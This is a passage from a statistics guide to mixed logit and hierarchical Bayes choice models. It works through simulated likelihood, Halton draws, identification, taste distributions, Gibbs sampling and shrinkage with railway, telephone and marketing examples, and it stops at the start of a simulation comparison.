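Suppose a railway offers a quiet car and an ordinary car at the same price, and the coefficient for the quiet car is normally distributed across travelers with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. On any one trip, half the travelers choose the quiet car. The cross-sectional likelihood treats a traveler's trips as independent, so it gives a probability of 0.5⁴, or 6%, that a traveler chooses the quiet car four times in a row. The panel likelihood gives 23%, because it keeps each traveler's coefficient the same across trips.

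The cross-sectional likelihood can still estimate the right mixing distribution when single choices identify it, but it ignores the information in the link between a person's choices. *Mixed logit and preference heterogeneity*, a guide to the R package choicer, compares fits with and without that link on simulated data from 300 people who made six choices each. Without the link, the standard errors of the parameters for spread and correlation were 1.6 to 1.9 times as large, while those of the other parameters were at most 1.2 times as large. Some of this gap arises because the two fits used different standard error formulas. The analyst can't compare the log-likelihoods of the two fits, because they describe different events.

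### Simulated maximum likelihood

With one or two varying coefficients, a computer can evaluate the integral on a grid, as the first applications to individual customers did. Ten grid points per coefficient means 100 points for two coefficients but ten billion for ten. Analysts therefore average over random draws of tastes instead:

1. For each person, draw R sets of standard normal numbers z, one number per varying coefficient, and store them.
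2. Turn each set into taste coefficients, β = b + Lz, where b contains the means and L is a matrix that sets the spreads and correlations.
3. For each draw, compute the logit probability of every choice the person made, and multiply them together.
4. Average these products over the R draws.
5. Take the log of each person's average and add up the logs.
6. Adjust b and L to increase this sum, and return to step 2 until it stops rising.

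The analyst has to reuse the stored numbers in every round. With new draws each time, the sum would change even if b and L stayed the same, so a higher sum might come from the draws rather than from better values of b and L. Estimates from a plain logit make good starting values for b, and several starts are worth trying. If the mixing distribution is symmetric, the analyst can ignore the sign of a negative standard deviation in the output.

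The table shows steps 1 to 3 for a traveler who chose the quiet car four times, using seven draws.

| Draw between 0 and 1 | Standard normal value | Quiet-car coefficient | Probability of four quiet cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 6.3% |
| 1/4 | −0.67 | −1.35 | 0.2% |
| 3/4 | 0.67 | 1.35 | 39.7% |
| 1/8 | −1.15 | −2.30 | 0.01% |
| 5/8 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 18.3% |
| 3/8 | −0.32 | −0.64 | 1.4% |
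| 7/8 | 1.15 | 2.30 | 68.2% |

The average is 19%, compared with an exact value of 23%, partly because seven draws include nobody with a very strong liking for quiet.

These draws come from a Halton sequence, which fills the interval from 0 to 1 evenly. The sequence for the prime 2 starts at 1/2 and then repeatedly halves the remaining gaps. A second coefficient uses the prime 3 (1/3, 2/3, 1/9, 4/9, 7/9 and so on), and a third uses 5. *Halton Sequences for Mixed Logit*, a 1999 working paper by Kenneth Train, found less simulation error with 100 Halton draws than with 1,000 random ones, but cautioned that the result needed further investigation.

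Halton draws work less well with many varying coefficients. The seventh and eighth coefficients use the primes 17 and 19. Their sequences start 1/17, 2/17, 3/17 and 1/19, 2/19, 3/19, so the first 16 draws rise together as if the two tastes were correlated. Shuffling the sequences reduces this problem. *Quasi-Random Simulation of Discrete Choice Models* (Sándor and Train, 2004) compared Halton draws with other evenly spread sequences known as nets. All did far better than independent random draws, and one of the nets did best.

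### How many draws to use

Averaging over random draws gives an unbiased estimate of the probability, but the log of that estimate tends to be too low. With 100 random draws, the expected log for the traveler with four quiet cars is about 0.008 too low. Over 1,000 such travelers, the log-likelihood would be about 8 too low, which could change how two models compare.

According to McFadden and Train, the number of draws must grow faster than the square root of the number of people for simulation error to become negligible in large samples. For 4,654 people the square root is about 68, but McFadden and Train warn that a moderate sample may need considerably more draws than that. Models with ten varying coefficients can need more than 20,000 draws, even with an efficient sequence.

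Too few draws can also make the estimates look more precise than they are. McFadden and Train recalculated standard errors for Brownstone and Train's study of alternative vehicles, which had 4,654 respondents. For the standard deviation of the taste for luggage space, a common formula gave a standard error of 1.05 with 50 draws and 1.25 with 250, so the estimate appeared less precise with more draws. McFadden and Train recommend a robust formula that allows for simulation noise, which gave 2.77 with 50 draws and 1.66 with 250.

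### When too few draws hide an unidentified model

Chiou and Walker showed in *Masking Identification of Discrete Choice Models under Simulation Methods* that a model the data can't identify may produce ordinary-looking results unless the number of simulation draws is large. One of their examples used 434 households' choices among five telephone plans, three with a flat fee and two with metered calls. The model gave each group of plans its own random taste with its own standard deviation. Only the difference between the two tastes affects which group a household prefers, and the variance of that difference is the sum of the two variances. The data can therefore be used to estimate the sum but not the two variances separately.

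| Draws | Standard deviation, metered plans | Standard deviation, flat plans | Square root of the summed variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 random | 0.81 | 2.91 | 3.02 |
| 5,000 random | 3.07 | 0.24 | 3.08 |
| 1,000 Halton | 2.65 | 1.51 | 3.05 |
| 2,000 Halton | no valid standard errors | | |

An analyst using 2,000 random draws would conclude that households differ in their taste for flat plans but not for metered ones. Using 5,000 draws would lead to the opposite conclusion, and the problem became apparent only in the last run.

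Suppose the software uses one draw per person. Each person's coefficient is b + σz, where z is a known number, so σ is the coefficient on an extra variable, z times the attribute. The model is then a plain logit, whose log-likelihood has a single peak unless the variables are collinear. With a handful of draws, part of this artificial peak remains. As the number of draws rises, the log-likelihood flattens in the direction the data can't identify.

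A model that is identified in principle can fail in the same way if the sample is too small. Chiou and Walker simulated 50 people whose tastes had a standard deviation of 2. They estimated that standard deviation as 0.76 with 10 random draws and 4.56 with 35, and the software found no solution with 100. In a dataset of 3,132 DVD purchases, the estimates looked acceptable with 200 random draws or 100 Halton draws, but the software failed to converge with 1,000 random draws or 200 Halton draws. At the time, most studies used 200 to 300 draws.

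No fixed number of draws is always enough, so analysts should keep doubling the number until both the estimates and their standard errors stop changing. In one of Chiou and Walker's simulations, the estimates were fairly stable at 1,000 draws, but the standard errors were still rising. Adding draws can reveal this problem, but fixing it requires better data or a simpler model.

### Signs and willingness to pay

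Most analysts choose a normal mixing distribution, which needs only a mean and a standard deviation for each coefficient and usually lets the software converge. But a normal distribution has no bounds, so a coefficient with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 is below zero for 16% of people. This may be true of quiet cars, which some people dislike, but for price it is absurd, because it means one person in six prefers to pay more for the same ticket.

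A normally distributed price coefficient is especially troublesome for estimating willingness to pay, because the calculation divides by that coefficient. Suppose every traveler has a travel-time coefficient of −1 per hour, and the price coefficient averages −0.10 per euro. A traveler with the average price coefficient would pay €10 to save an hour, but one with −0.01 would pay €100 and one with −0.001 would pay €1,000. The table compares four assumptions about the price coefficient.

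| Price coefficient | Prefer to pay more | Value an hour above €100 | Average value of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 for everyone | 0% | 0% | €10 |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.10 | 16% | 2.5% | undefined |
| Lognormal, standard deviation 0.10 | 0% | 0.9% | €20 |
| Triangular, from −0.20 to 0 | 0% | 0.5% | €14 |

With the normal distribution, the average does not exist because too many people have coefficients close to zero. Software will still report an average of simulated values, but that number will jump whenever a draw lands near zero.

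A lognormal coefficient is the exponential of a normal one, with the sign reversed for price so that everyone in the model dislikes paying. In the table, the distribution's long tail raises the average value of an hour to €20, although half of all travelers value it at less than €14. Lognormal models can also be hard to fit.

Bounded distributions rule out extreme values at one or both ends. The triangular distribution in the table runs from zero to twice its mean, so the analyst estimates only the mean, but the mean then fixes the spread. The Johnson S_B distribution squeezes a normal variable between two bounds, and can be skewed or have two peaks. Yuan, You and Boyle (2015) report in *A guide to heterogeneity features captured by parametric and nonparametric mixing distributions* that its bounds are hard to estimate, because moving them apart has much the same effect as raising the variance.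 Several of the studies they review fixed the bounds in advance or searched for them by trial and error.

Two other solutions avoid dividing by a random number. The analyst can give everybody the same price coefficient, at the cost of assuming that rich and poor respond equally to a price rise. Or the analyst can rewrite utility as

U = −α × (price + w × hours) + ε

and choose a distribution for w, the value of an hour in euros, directly. An assumption about w is easier to judge than one about the ratio of two coefficients, because most people have some idea of what an hour on a train is worth.

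Allowing tastes to vary can change the estimated average. Gibbons and Sunding (2026) estimated what anglers in New York State would pay to avoid warnings against eating the fish. Plain logits gave $2.91 to $5.96 per day, while mixed logits gave averages of $1.16 to $1.72. A government weighing the cost of a cleanup would reach different conclusions from the two sets of figures, so it should check how much the mixed logit's average changes under other plausible distributions of tastes.

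### A survey of train trips

The documentation for the R package mlogit includes a mixed logit fitted to a survey in which travelers chose between two hypothetical train trips that differed in price, travel time, number of changes and comfort. All coefficients except the one on price are normally distributed and can be correlated, and the model uses the panel likelihood. Below, a positive coefficient means that a traveler likes an improvement, such as an hour or a euro saved.

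| | Plain logit coefficient | Value in the plain logit | Standard deviation in the mixed logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One euro saved | 0.067 | | none |
| One hour saved | 1.72 | €26 | 5.35 |
| One change avoided | 0.33 | €5 | 1.76 |
| One class more comfortable | 0.95 | €14 | 2.81 |

In the mixed logit, the mean coefficient for an hour is 4.89 and the price coefficient is 0.147. Both are more than twice as large as in the plain logit, which treats disagreement between travelers as randomness. The average value of an hour is the ratio of the two coefficients, so it rises less, from €26 to €33. The standard deviation of that value is €36, and the middle half of travelers value an hour at between €9 and €58.

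Twice the log-likelihood is 388 higher than in the plain logit, for six extra parameters, which is very strong evidence that travelers differ. The evidence that their tastes follow a normal distribution is much weaker. A normal distribution with a mean of 4.89 and a standard deviation of 5.35 implies that 18% of travelers prefer a longer trip at the same price. Some people may enjoy trains, but more likely many travelers hardly care about time and a few care a great deal. A symmetric distribution wide enough to include those few has to extend below zero.

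The correlation between the tastes for time and comfort is 0.37, so travelers who would pay more for speed also tend to pay more for comfort. The estimated spreads imply that the value of saving an hour and moving up a class has a standard deviation of €47, compared with €41 if the two tastes were unrelated. A railway planning a faster and more comfortable train would therefore find more customers willing to pay a very high price, and also more who would pay very little. The correlation may partly reflect differences in scale between people.

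Allowing the coefficients to be correlated adds three parameters and raises twice the log-likelihood by 43. But the number of correlations grows quickly with the number of coefficients. Ten coefficients have ten variances and 45 correlations, and most surveys don't contain enough information to estimate them all well.

An implausible spread can also indicate that a coefficient reflects something besides taste. In the vehicle study, the coefficient for luggage space has a mean of 1.70 and a standard deviation of 5.99, which would mean that 39% of people want less luggage space. McFadden and Train think the size of the random effects in that model suggests that they also capture unrecorded factors common to several vehicles.

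### What the approximation theorem guarantees

Researchers often justify a mixed logit by citing McFadden and Train's proof that it can approximate any random utility model. The theorem assumes that utility is a bounded, continuous function of observed attributes, observed characteristics of the person and unobserved factors. It also has these conditions:

- The observed attributes and characteristics stay within closed, bounded ranges.
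- The number of options has an upper limit, and the options all differ in their observed attributes (which can include a brand name).
- Ties for the highest utility have probability zero.
- The distribution of people's unobserved tastes does not depend on which options they face, and the distribution of an option's unobserved attributes does not depend on who is choosing.

For any margin of error, there is then a mixed logit whose choice probabilities are within that margin for every person and every choice set.

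The proof approximates the true utility function with a polynomial and adds a small extreme value term, which turns the model into a mixed logit. The variables in that logit can include squares and products of the original attributes, and the mixing distribution can take many shapes. The theorem assumes the analyst is free to choose both, so it does not cover a model restricted to be linear in price and time with normal coefficients. McFadden and Train acknowledge that the theorem offers no practical guidance on choosing a simple mixing distribution or the number of terms, and that the data may not identify the approximating model.

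In the quiet-car example, a normal mixture can fit well and still forecast badly. Suppose the coefficient for the quiet car is 2 for half the travelers and −2 for the other half, and everyone has a price coefficient of −0.10 per euro. The railway asks each traveler twice to choose between the two cars at the same price. Half the answers favor the quiet car, and 79% of travelers give the same answer twice. A normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3.4 reproduces both figures. But if the railway then charged €40 extra for the quiet car, the normal model would predict that 15% of travelers would choose it, when only 6% actually would. The theorem still holds, because a mixed logit with a two-point distribution would be exactly right, but the analyst fitted a normal distribution instead.

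McFadden and Train also offer a test for whether a plain logit needs mixing. For each attribute, the analyst calculates half the squared difference between an option's value and the choice set's average, with the average weighted by the plain logit's predicted probabilities. If adding these variables to the plain logit improves the fit significantly, the coefficients probably vary. The test needs no simulation, but it often misses real variation. With 1,000 simulated choices and a 5% significance level, it detected a population divided between coefficients of −0.5 and 1.5 only 8% of the time. When half the people cared about one attribute and half about another, it detected the variation 40% of the time. A similar test can check whether a fitted mixed logit needs more mixing. McFadden and Train expect this test to have low power too, and they advise using a lenient significance level for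 it, to err toward allowing more variation.

### More flexible distributions

An analyst can estimate the distribution of tastes without assuming its shape. In *A simple estimator for the distribution of random coefficients*, Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011) start with a fixed grid of possible tastes and calculate the probability that a person with the tastes at each grid point would choose each option. The share of people who choose an option is then a weighted average of these probabilities, in which only the weights are unknown. A least-squares regression of the observed choices on the probabilities estimates the weights, which can't be negative and must add up to one. The software can't get stuck at an inferior local solution, as it can with a latent class logit, where the analyst also has to estimate the tastes of each class.

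Fox and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated people who each made one choice, either buying one of ten products or buying nothing. Two taste coefficients were drawn from a mixture of two, four or six normal distributions. For samples of 10,000 people, the table gives the typical error in the estimated share of people whose coefficients both lie below given values.

| True distribution | Grid of 36 points | Grid of 81 points | Single fitted normal |
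|---|---|---|---|
| Two normals | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.30 |
| Four normals | 0.041 | 0.094 | 0.16 |
| Six normals | 0.043 | 0.067 | 0.19 |

Increasing the sample to 2,000 people left the single normal's error about the same, because the error came from the normal's shape. The choice of grid also matters, since the larger grid did worse than the smaller one in two of the three cases. Fox and colleagues suggest choosing the grid by cross-validation, which means fitting the model with several grids, leaving out part of the data each time, and keeping the grid that best predicts the omitted choices.

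These simulations suit the method because the samples were large, the attributes varied widely and the grid covered nearly all the true tastes. Fox and colleagues intend the estimator for large samples and expect Bayesian methods to do better in small ones. *A simple nonparametric approach to estimating the distribution of random coefficients* (Fox, Kim and Yang, 2011) gives conditions under which the estimate converges to the true distribution, but convergence can be slow. With nine grid points per coefficient, the grid has 81 points for two coefficients and 59,049 for five. Reliable standard errors are hard to obtain because many of the weights are exactly zero. With 81 points and 10,000 people, only 9 to 17 points had positive weights on average.

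Panel data create another difficulty, because the regression treats every possible sequence of choices as a separate outcome. The New Zealand drivers each chose among three roads 16 times, so 43 million sequences were possible. The EM algorithm avoids this difficulty by using only the sequences that people chose. With a fixed grid, it needs to update only the weights. Yuan and colleagues report that it can therefore handle hundreds of thousands of grid points.

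A mixture of normals is a smoother alternative that gives each class its own normal distribution of tastes instead of a single set of coefficients. With enough classes, it can approximate any continuous distribution. For five correlated coefficients, each additional class adds 21 parameters: five means, 15 variances and covariances, and a class share. According to Yuan and colleagues, most applications use only two or three classes, and convergence problems are common. Other flexible methods use polynomials or splines and are easier to fit, but the versions they review assume that a person's tastes for different attributes are unrelated.

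All of these methods need better data than a single normal does. Even for ordinary mixed logits, Hensher and Greene (2002) warned that analysts need "extremely high quality data" to take advantage of the model. If the sample is small, a bounded distribution that keeps the price coefficient negative is usually a better choice than a flexible one that the data can barely identify.

A flexible fit can still help the analyst choose a simpler model. If the fitted distribution has a spike at zero and a smooth spread elsewhere, the analyst can replace it with two classes, one that ignores the attribute and one with normally distributed tastes. Yuan and colleagues describe a study by Campbell and Doherty that used this structure for chicken with extra safety testing, traceability and animal welfare standards. A niche of shoppers would pay a premium and the rest would pay nothing extra. A single normal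 distribution would have led the producer to charge the niche too little and to expect sales to people who would never buy.

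## Estimating each person's tastes with hierarchical Bayes

A railway that wants to send each customer a different offer needs to estimate each customer's tastes, even if the customer has bought only five tickets. Hierarchical Bayes does this by combining the customer's choices with information about tastes in general from the rest of the sample.

### Three levels

A Bayesian analyst describes an unknown quantity with a probability distribution: a prior before seeing the data and a posterior afterward. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. The hierarchical model has three levels:

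1. Person i's choices follow a logit with that person's own coefficients, β_i.
2. The β_i come from a population distribution, usually a normal with mean b and covariance matrix W.
3. The analyst puts priors on b and W.

The first two levels are the mixed logit of the previous section. Rossi and Allenby, in *Bayesian Statistics and Marketing* (2003), call the population distribution a prior too, because it describes what the analyst would believe about a customer before seeing any of that customer's choices. The third level allows the data to determine how spread out this distribution is. The posterior for all the unknowns together is

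p(b, W, β₁, …, β_N | data) ∝ p(b, W) Π_i [N(β_i | b, W) Π_t P(y_it | β_i)]

where N(β_i | b, W) is the normal density and P is the logit formula.

*On the Similarity of Classical and Bayesian Estimates of Individual Mean Partworths* (Huber and Train, 2000) fitted this model to 361 electricity customers with six coefficients each. The unknowns were 2,166 personal coefficients, plus six means and 21 variances and covariances. No formula gives the posterior of so many unknowns, so a computer draws thousands of samples from it.

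### One cycle of the sampler

The standard algorithm, Gibbs sampling, updates one block of unknowns at a time while holding the others fixed at their latest values. Each cycle has three steps.

1. For each person, propose new coefficients by adding a small random step to the current ones. Multiply the probability of the person's choices by the population density, once at the proposed coefficients and once at the current ones, and divide the first product by the second. If the ratio is above one, accept the proposal. Otherwise accept it with a probability equal to the ratio, and if it fails, keep the current coefficients for another cycle. This is the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm.
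2. Draw a new b from a normal distribution centered on the average of everyone's current coefficients, with covariance W/N. (This assumes a flat prior on b.)
3. Draw a new W from an inverse Wishart distribution, a standard distribution for covariance matrices. Its center is a compromise between the current spread of the β_i around b and the prior's guess.

To illustrate the first step, suppose the coefficient for a quiet train car has a population mean of 1 and a variance of 1. A traveler's current coefficient is 1, and the computer proposes 2. If the traveler chose the quiet car on three trips out of four, those choices are 0.78 times as probable at 2 as at 1. The population density at 2 is 0.61 times the density at 1. The product is 0.47, so the computer accepts the proposal 47% of the time. If the traveler chose the quiet car on all four trips, the choices are 2.11 times as probable at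 2 as at 1. The product is then 1.28, and the computer always accepts the proposal because the product is above 1.

The sampler evaluates only plain logit probabilities and treats the current β_i as data in steps 2 and 3, so it never calculates the integral over tastes that makes simulated maximum likelihood slow. The average of a person's β_i over many cycles estimates that person's tastes, and the variation between cycles shows how uncertain that estimate is.

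### Burn-in and convergence

The first draws depend on arbitrary starting values, so analysts discard them as burn-in. To check whether the burn-in was long enough, they usually run several chains from widely separated starting points (Bierlaire, 2025, *Bayesian Estimation for Discrete Choice Models*). After burn-in, the chains should be impossible to tell apart.

Successive draws resemble each other, so 10,000 draws contain less information than 10,000 independent ones. The effective sample size measures how much less:

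ESS = R / (1 + 2 Σ_k ρ_k)

where R is the number of draws after burn-in and ρ_k is the correlation between draws k cycles apart. If that correlation is 0.95 for neighboring draws and declines as 0.95^k, 10,000 draws are worth only about 256 independent ones.

Metropolis-Hastings explores the posterior slowly when its random steps are too small or too large. The sampler accepts nearly all tiny steps, but they barely move the chain, and it rejects most large ones. Rossi and Allenby warn that an analyst may stop a slow chain and conclude that the posterior is very narrow, when the chain has explored only a small part of it. They advise testing the sampler on simulated data. Newer software such as Stan, PyMC and Biogeme mostly avoids the problem with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the log posterior to propose long moves that are likely to be accepted.

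An unidentified model can be harder to notice with hierarchical Bayes than with maximum likelihood. In Chiou and Walker's telephone example, the software eventually failed to produce standard errors. A Bayesian sampler with a proper prior keeps producing draws, because the prior supplies the information the data lack. Bierlaire suggests comparing each parameter's posterior variance with its prior variance. If they are about the same, the data have added little information about that parameter.

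### How shrinkage works

Hierarchical Bayes pulls each person's estimate toward the population mean, which statisticians call shrinkage. If a person's own choices give an estimate β̂ with sampling variance s², and the population has mean b and variance W, the combined estimate is

(W × β̂ + s² × b) / (W + s²)

If tastes in a population have mean 1 and variance 1, and a person's own choices give an estimate of 3 with a sampling variance of 4, the combined estimate is (3 + 4)/5, or 1.4. If the sampling variance is 0.25, the combined estimate is 3.25/1.25, or 2.6. Reaching a variance of 0.25 takes at least 16 choices if the options differ by one unit of the attribute, and many more if the person nearly always chooses the same way.

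This formula approximates the logit case by treating the likelihood of a person's choices as a normal curve in β, which is often wrong when there are few choices. The traveler who took the quiet car four times out of four has no finite estimate based on those choices alone. Calculating the posterior directly from the logit formula gives this traveler an estimate of 1.7, and gives 2.6 for one who took it 20 times out of 20. Rossi and Allenby point out that many consumers never buy some of the available brands, so the population distribution largely determines their estimates.

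The formula shrinks everyone's estimate toward the population mean by the same proportion, however unusual the person is. With a sampling variance of 4, an own estimate of 11 becomes 3. This is sensible if the 11 is mostly sampling noise, but it understates the person's taste if they really are an enthusiast. Andrews and colleagues also tried a Student t population distribution, whose fatter tails make extreme tastes more probable.

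### Why person-level estimates look too similar

Analysts often plot a histogram of everyone's posterior means and read it as the distribution of tastes. The histogram is too narrow. Huber and Train explain that a person's estimate can be seen as the average taste of all the customers who would make the same choices in the same situations. Averages vary less than the individuals they summarize:

variance of tastes = variance of posterior means + average posterior variance

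In the shrinkage example, the true variance is 1. With a sampling variance of 4, the posterior means have a variance of only 0.2.

| | Standard deviation | Share below zero |
|---|---|---|
| Actual tastes | 1.00 | 16% |
| Posterior means, sampling variance 0.25 | 0.89 | 13% |
| Posterior means, sampling variance 4 | 0.45 | 1% |

An analyst who counted the negative posterior means in the last row would wrongly conclude that almost nobody dislikes the quiet car. The estimated W gives the right spread of tastes, as does a histogram that pools many draws of each person's β_i. Clustering the posterior means is also a poor way to look for segments, because shrinkage may already have closed the gaps between them.

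### When the prior determines the spread

A common default prior for W, described by Rossi and Allenby, sets the expected value of W's inverse to the identity matrix, which amounts to guessing a variance of 1 for each coefficient. It has only three more degrees of freedom than there are coefficients. With only one coefficient, the prior has the same weight in step 3 of the sampler as four additional people. That seems negligible with hundreds of respondents, and Rossi and Allenby say that the data usually seem to overwhelm the prior.

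But the tastes used in step 3 are drawn by the sampler rather than observed. If people make few choices, the draws depend heavily on the current W, and the prior can have far more influence than four people would. The table shows this for 100 people whose tastes have a true variance of 0.25. It uses the normal approximation and a known mean, and assumes that the spread of each person's own estimate around that mean is exactly what the true variance implies.

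| | Prior guess of 1 | Prior guess of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling variance 4 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| Sampling variance 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

When each person's choices are uninformative, changing the prior multiplies the estimated variance of tastes by almost five. This variance affects shrinkage, so the larger estimate gives a person's own choices about four times as much weight.

The default prior can be unreasonable for some units of measurement. The first section's traveler had a price coefficient of −0.10 per euro, and a variance of 1 would mean a standard deviation ten times the size of that coefficient. Measuring price in tens of euros changes the coefficient to −1, for which the same prior is much more plausible. Analysts should put attributes on comparable scales before relying on any default.

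A sensitivity test takes three or four more fits. The analyst multiplies the prior guess by 10, divides it by 10, and raises the degrees of freedom slightly, then compares the results that matter for the decision, such as the share of customers who would pay €5 for a quiet car. If those results change, the choices don't contain enough information about the spread of tastes, and the report should give the full range of results. Asking each person more questions will usually help more than changing the prior again.

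When more data are not available, an older study can supply the prior. Xie, Hillel and Jin (2021), in *An Early Stopping Bayesian Data Assimilation Approach for Mixed-Logit Estimation*, start from a travel model fitted to a larger dataset, update it with a small sample from a new place or period, and stop the sampler before it converges, to limit overfitting. In two case studies, their models predicted choices better than both an ordinary hierarchical Bayes fit from random starting values and the same updating without the early stop. The method makes sense for forecasting, but draws from a sampler that has not converged don't represent the posterior, so their spread is not a reliable measure of uncertainty.

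### Agreement with classical estimates

Person-level estimates don't require Bayesian estimation. After fitting a mixed logit by maximum likelihood, an analyst can draw many sets of tastes β_r from the estimated mixing distribution and weight each one by L_i(β_r), the probability it gives to person i's observed choices:

estimate for person i = Σ_r L_i(β_r) β_r / Σ_r L_i(β_r)

For given values of b and W, this is the same posterior mean that the Gibbs sampler estimates. The classical method fixes b and W at their estimates, while the Bayesian method averages over their posterior distribution.

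Huber and Train compared the two on their electricity customers, who each made 12 choices among four suppliers. The suppliers differed in price, contract length, type of company and whether rates varied by time of day or by season. The researchers assumed that tastes were normally distributed and correlated, and they kept each customer's last choice for testing.

| | Classical average | Bayesian average | Correlation across customers |
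|---|---|---|---|
| Price, per cent per kilowatt-hour | −1.04 | −1.12 | 0.975 |
| Contract length, per year | −0.26 | −0.29 | 0.988 |
| Local utility | 2.71 | 2.82 | 0.985 |
| Well-known company | 2.09 | 2.19 | 0.978 |
| Time-of-day rates | −9.89 | −10.54 | 0.981 |
| Seasonal rates | −10.11 | −10.84 | 0.979 |

The Bayesian coefficients are all slightly larger than the classical ones, mostly because of a difference in scale that nearly disappears when they are converted to willingness to pay. The ratios of the average coefficients imply that customers would pay about 2.6 cents more per kilowatt-hour for the local utility than for an unfamiliar company by the classical estimates, and 2.5 cents more by the Bayesian ones. The classical estimates correctly predicted the last choice for 261 customers and the Bayesian estimates for 256, and their predictions matched for more than 96% of customers.

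*On the Similarity* used a single dataset, with 11 choices per person for estimation. *Differences Between Classical and Bayesian Estimates for Mixed Logit Models* (2017), a replication study, notes that the general belief that the two methods give similar results rests mainly on that paper. The agreement is also not evidence about whether tastes are normally distributed, since both methods assumed they were.

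Huber and Train therefore regard the choice as one of convenience. Maximum likelihood can have trouble finding the maximum when coefficients are lognormal, and it slows down as the covariance matrix grows, whereas Gibbs sampling handles a full matrix almost as easily as a restricted one. But the Gibbs sampler of the time was hard to use with other distributions, or with a price coefficient that is the same for everyone. Setting that coefficient's variance to zero doesn't work, because the sampler accepts new draws for some people and rejects them for others, leaving them with different coefficients. The analyst has to add a separate step to update the common coefficient. These difficulties matter less with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which doesn't need distributions that are easy to draw from.

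### What purchase histories are worth

Peter Rossi, Robert McCulloch and Greg Allenby put a monetary value on person-level estimates in a 1996 article, *The Value of Purchase History Data in Target Marketing*. They estimated household tastes with a random coefficient model and used the estimates to decide which coupon each household should get. Even with rather short purchase histories, targeted coupons raised net revenue 2.5 times as much as giving every household the same coupon. With only one observed purchase per household, they still raised it 50% more.

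Their calculation used the same demand model to choose the coupons and to predict how households would respond, so an error in the model could make a bad coupon look profitable. Smith, Seiler and Aggarwal (2021), in *Optimal Price Targeting*, avoided this by using actual purchases for the evaluation. They followed 581 households that bought mayonnaise, fitted the models to 15 months of data, and had each model assign every household a price of either $4.79 or $3.00 for Hellmann's. From the following seven months, they counted only the store visits on which the shelf price happened to match the assigned one. At one chain, the price was $3.00 on 17% of visits, so each matching visit at that price counted about six times to make up for those that did not match.

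| | Profit per 100 customers |
|---|---|
| No coupons | $5.50 |
| Coupon for everyone | $6.45 |
| Single logit with demographics | $5.74 |
| Single logit with demographics and purchase summaries | $7.14 |
| Neural network with the same data | $7.41 |
| Hierarchical logit with basic demographics | $7.53 |

The hierarchical logit gained $2.03 over sending no coupons, and the blanket coupon gained $0.95. The ratio of 2.1 is close to the earlier study's 2.5, despite the different product and method of evaluation. Demographics added little in both studies. The standard errors in the mayonnaise study are about 40 cents, too large to say that the hierarchical logit beats the neural network. The hierarchical logit's practical advantage is that it uses each household's full purchase record directly, while a neural network requires the analyst to decide how to summarize that record.

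Across the models, accuracy in predicting choices had almost no correlation with profit (−0.08). The most accurate model, a random forest using basic demographics, earned $5.24, less than sending no coupons. Households bought mayonnaise on only about 4% of their shopping trips, so a model can predict most trips correctly and still wrongly predict who responds to a discount.

### Mixtures of normals

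Rossi and Allenby note that if tastes have two peaks, as they might for brands, a single normal population distribution can hide the two groups by shrinking each person's estimate toward a common center. The mixture of normals from the previous section can keep such groups separate. Greg Allenby, Neeraj Arora and James Ginter used one as the population distribution in 1998, when nearly all hierarchical Bayes studies assumed a single peak.

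The sampler needs one more step per cycle to draw a class for each person. The probability of a class is proportional to its share times its density at the person's current coefficients. Steps 2 and 3 then update each class's mean and covariance matrix from its current members.

Suppose half of travelers have quiet-car coefficients around 2 and half around −2, with a variance of 0.25 within each half. One traveler's choices give an estimate of 2 with a sampling variance of 4. A single normal distribution with the same overall mean and variance shrinks this estimate to 1.0, while the mixture shrinks it only to 1.5, because it pulls the estimate mainly toward the nearer group. If a traveler's own estimate is 0, both models give a posterior mean of 0. But the mixture's posterior has peaks near 1.9 and −1.9, so the railway would learn that this traveler is probably not indifferent and that it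 should ask another question.

A latent class logit also yields person-level estimates, by averaging the classes' coefficients with the person's posterior membership probabilities as weights. Allenby and Rossi (1999), in *Marketing models of consumer heterogeneity*, were among the critics of such estimates, which can never lie outside the range of the classes. If the classes have price coefficients of −0.10 and −0.20, a customer who reacts more strongly than either can get at most −0.20. A mixture of normals has no such limit. (In simulations by Andrews and colleagues, though, latent classes recovered individual tastes about as well as hierarchical Bayes did.)

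Because class labels are arbitrary, they can switch during sampling, and averages over the draws may then mix different classes. One remedy is to fix the order of the class means, but Rossi and Allenby say this can slow the chain badly if the classes differ mainly in their variances. Label switching does not affect estimates of a person's own β_i or of a flexible population distribution, so an analyst who wants only these can ignore it.

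The added flexibility doesn't always help. In the mayonnaise study, a mixture of five normals yielded $7.38, compared with $7.53 for the single normal, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Faster approximations for large samples

The sampler processes every person in every cycle, which becomes slow with millions of customers. Variational Bayes replaces sampling with optimization. The analyst chooses a family of simple distributions, and the computer finds the member of that family closest to the posterior. In *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework*, Sfeir, Hess and colleagues (2025) used variational Bayes to estimate a model of drivers who learn from delays on their chosen routes. They chose the method because it remains practical with many parameters, and they identified three classes of drivers that learn in different ways.

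The drawback is an approximation error that more computing time does not remove. The simplest version treats the population mean b and each person's coefficients as independent in the posterior, although a higher b would raise everyone's estimate. In the normal example, with 100 people and a known population variance of 1, this version finds the correct posterior mean for b and for every person, but its standard deviation for b is 0.10 whatever the sampling variance. The correct standard deviation is 0.11 when the sampling variance is 0.25, and 0.22 when it is 4. Adding people reduces the approximate and correct standard deviations in the same proportion, so the approximate one remains too small by the same factor.

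Variational estimates are therefore safer for ranking customers than for judging how precisely the average taste is estimated, particularly when each customer has made few choices. Variational families that allow b and the β_i to be correlated reduce the error. One check is to fit the same model by both methods to a few thousand randomly chosen people and compare the standard deviations as well as the means.

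## Comparing discrete and continuous models and detecting overfitting

A railway can fit a latent class logit, a mixed logit and a hierarchical Bayes model to the same survey and may get different estimates of what its customers want. Nobody can observe a customer's true taste coefficients, so researchers test the methods on simulated people whose tastes they set. They also test them on real choices, where they can check only the predictions.

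### A simulation with known tastes

The simulated product ratings of Andrews and colleagues showed how often BIC selects too many classes. They also test how well each method recovers individual tastes. Each simulated person rated 18 or 27 products, which differed in six attributes with three levels each. The researchers varied the number of groups, their relative sizes, the distance between them, and the shape and variance of tastes within each group. Random error made up either 5% or 35% of the variance in the ratings.

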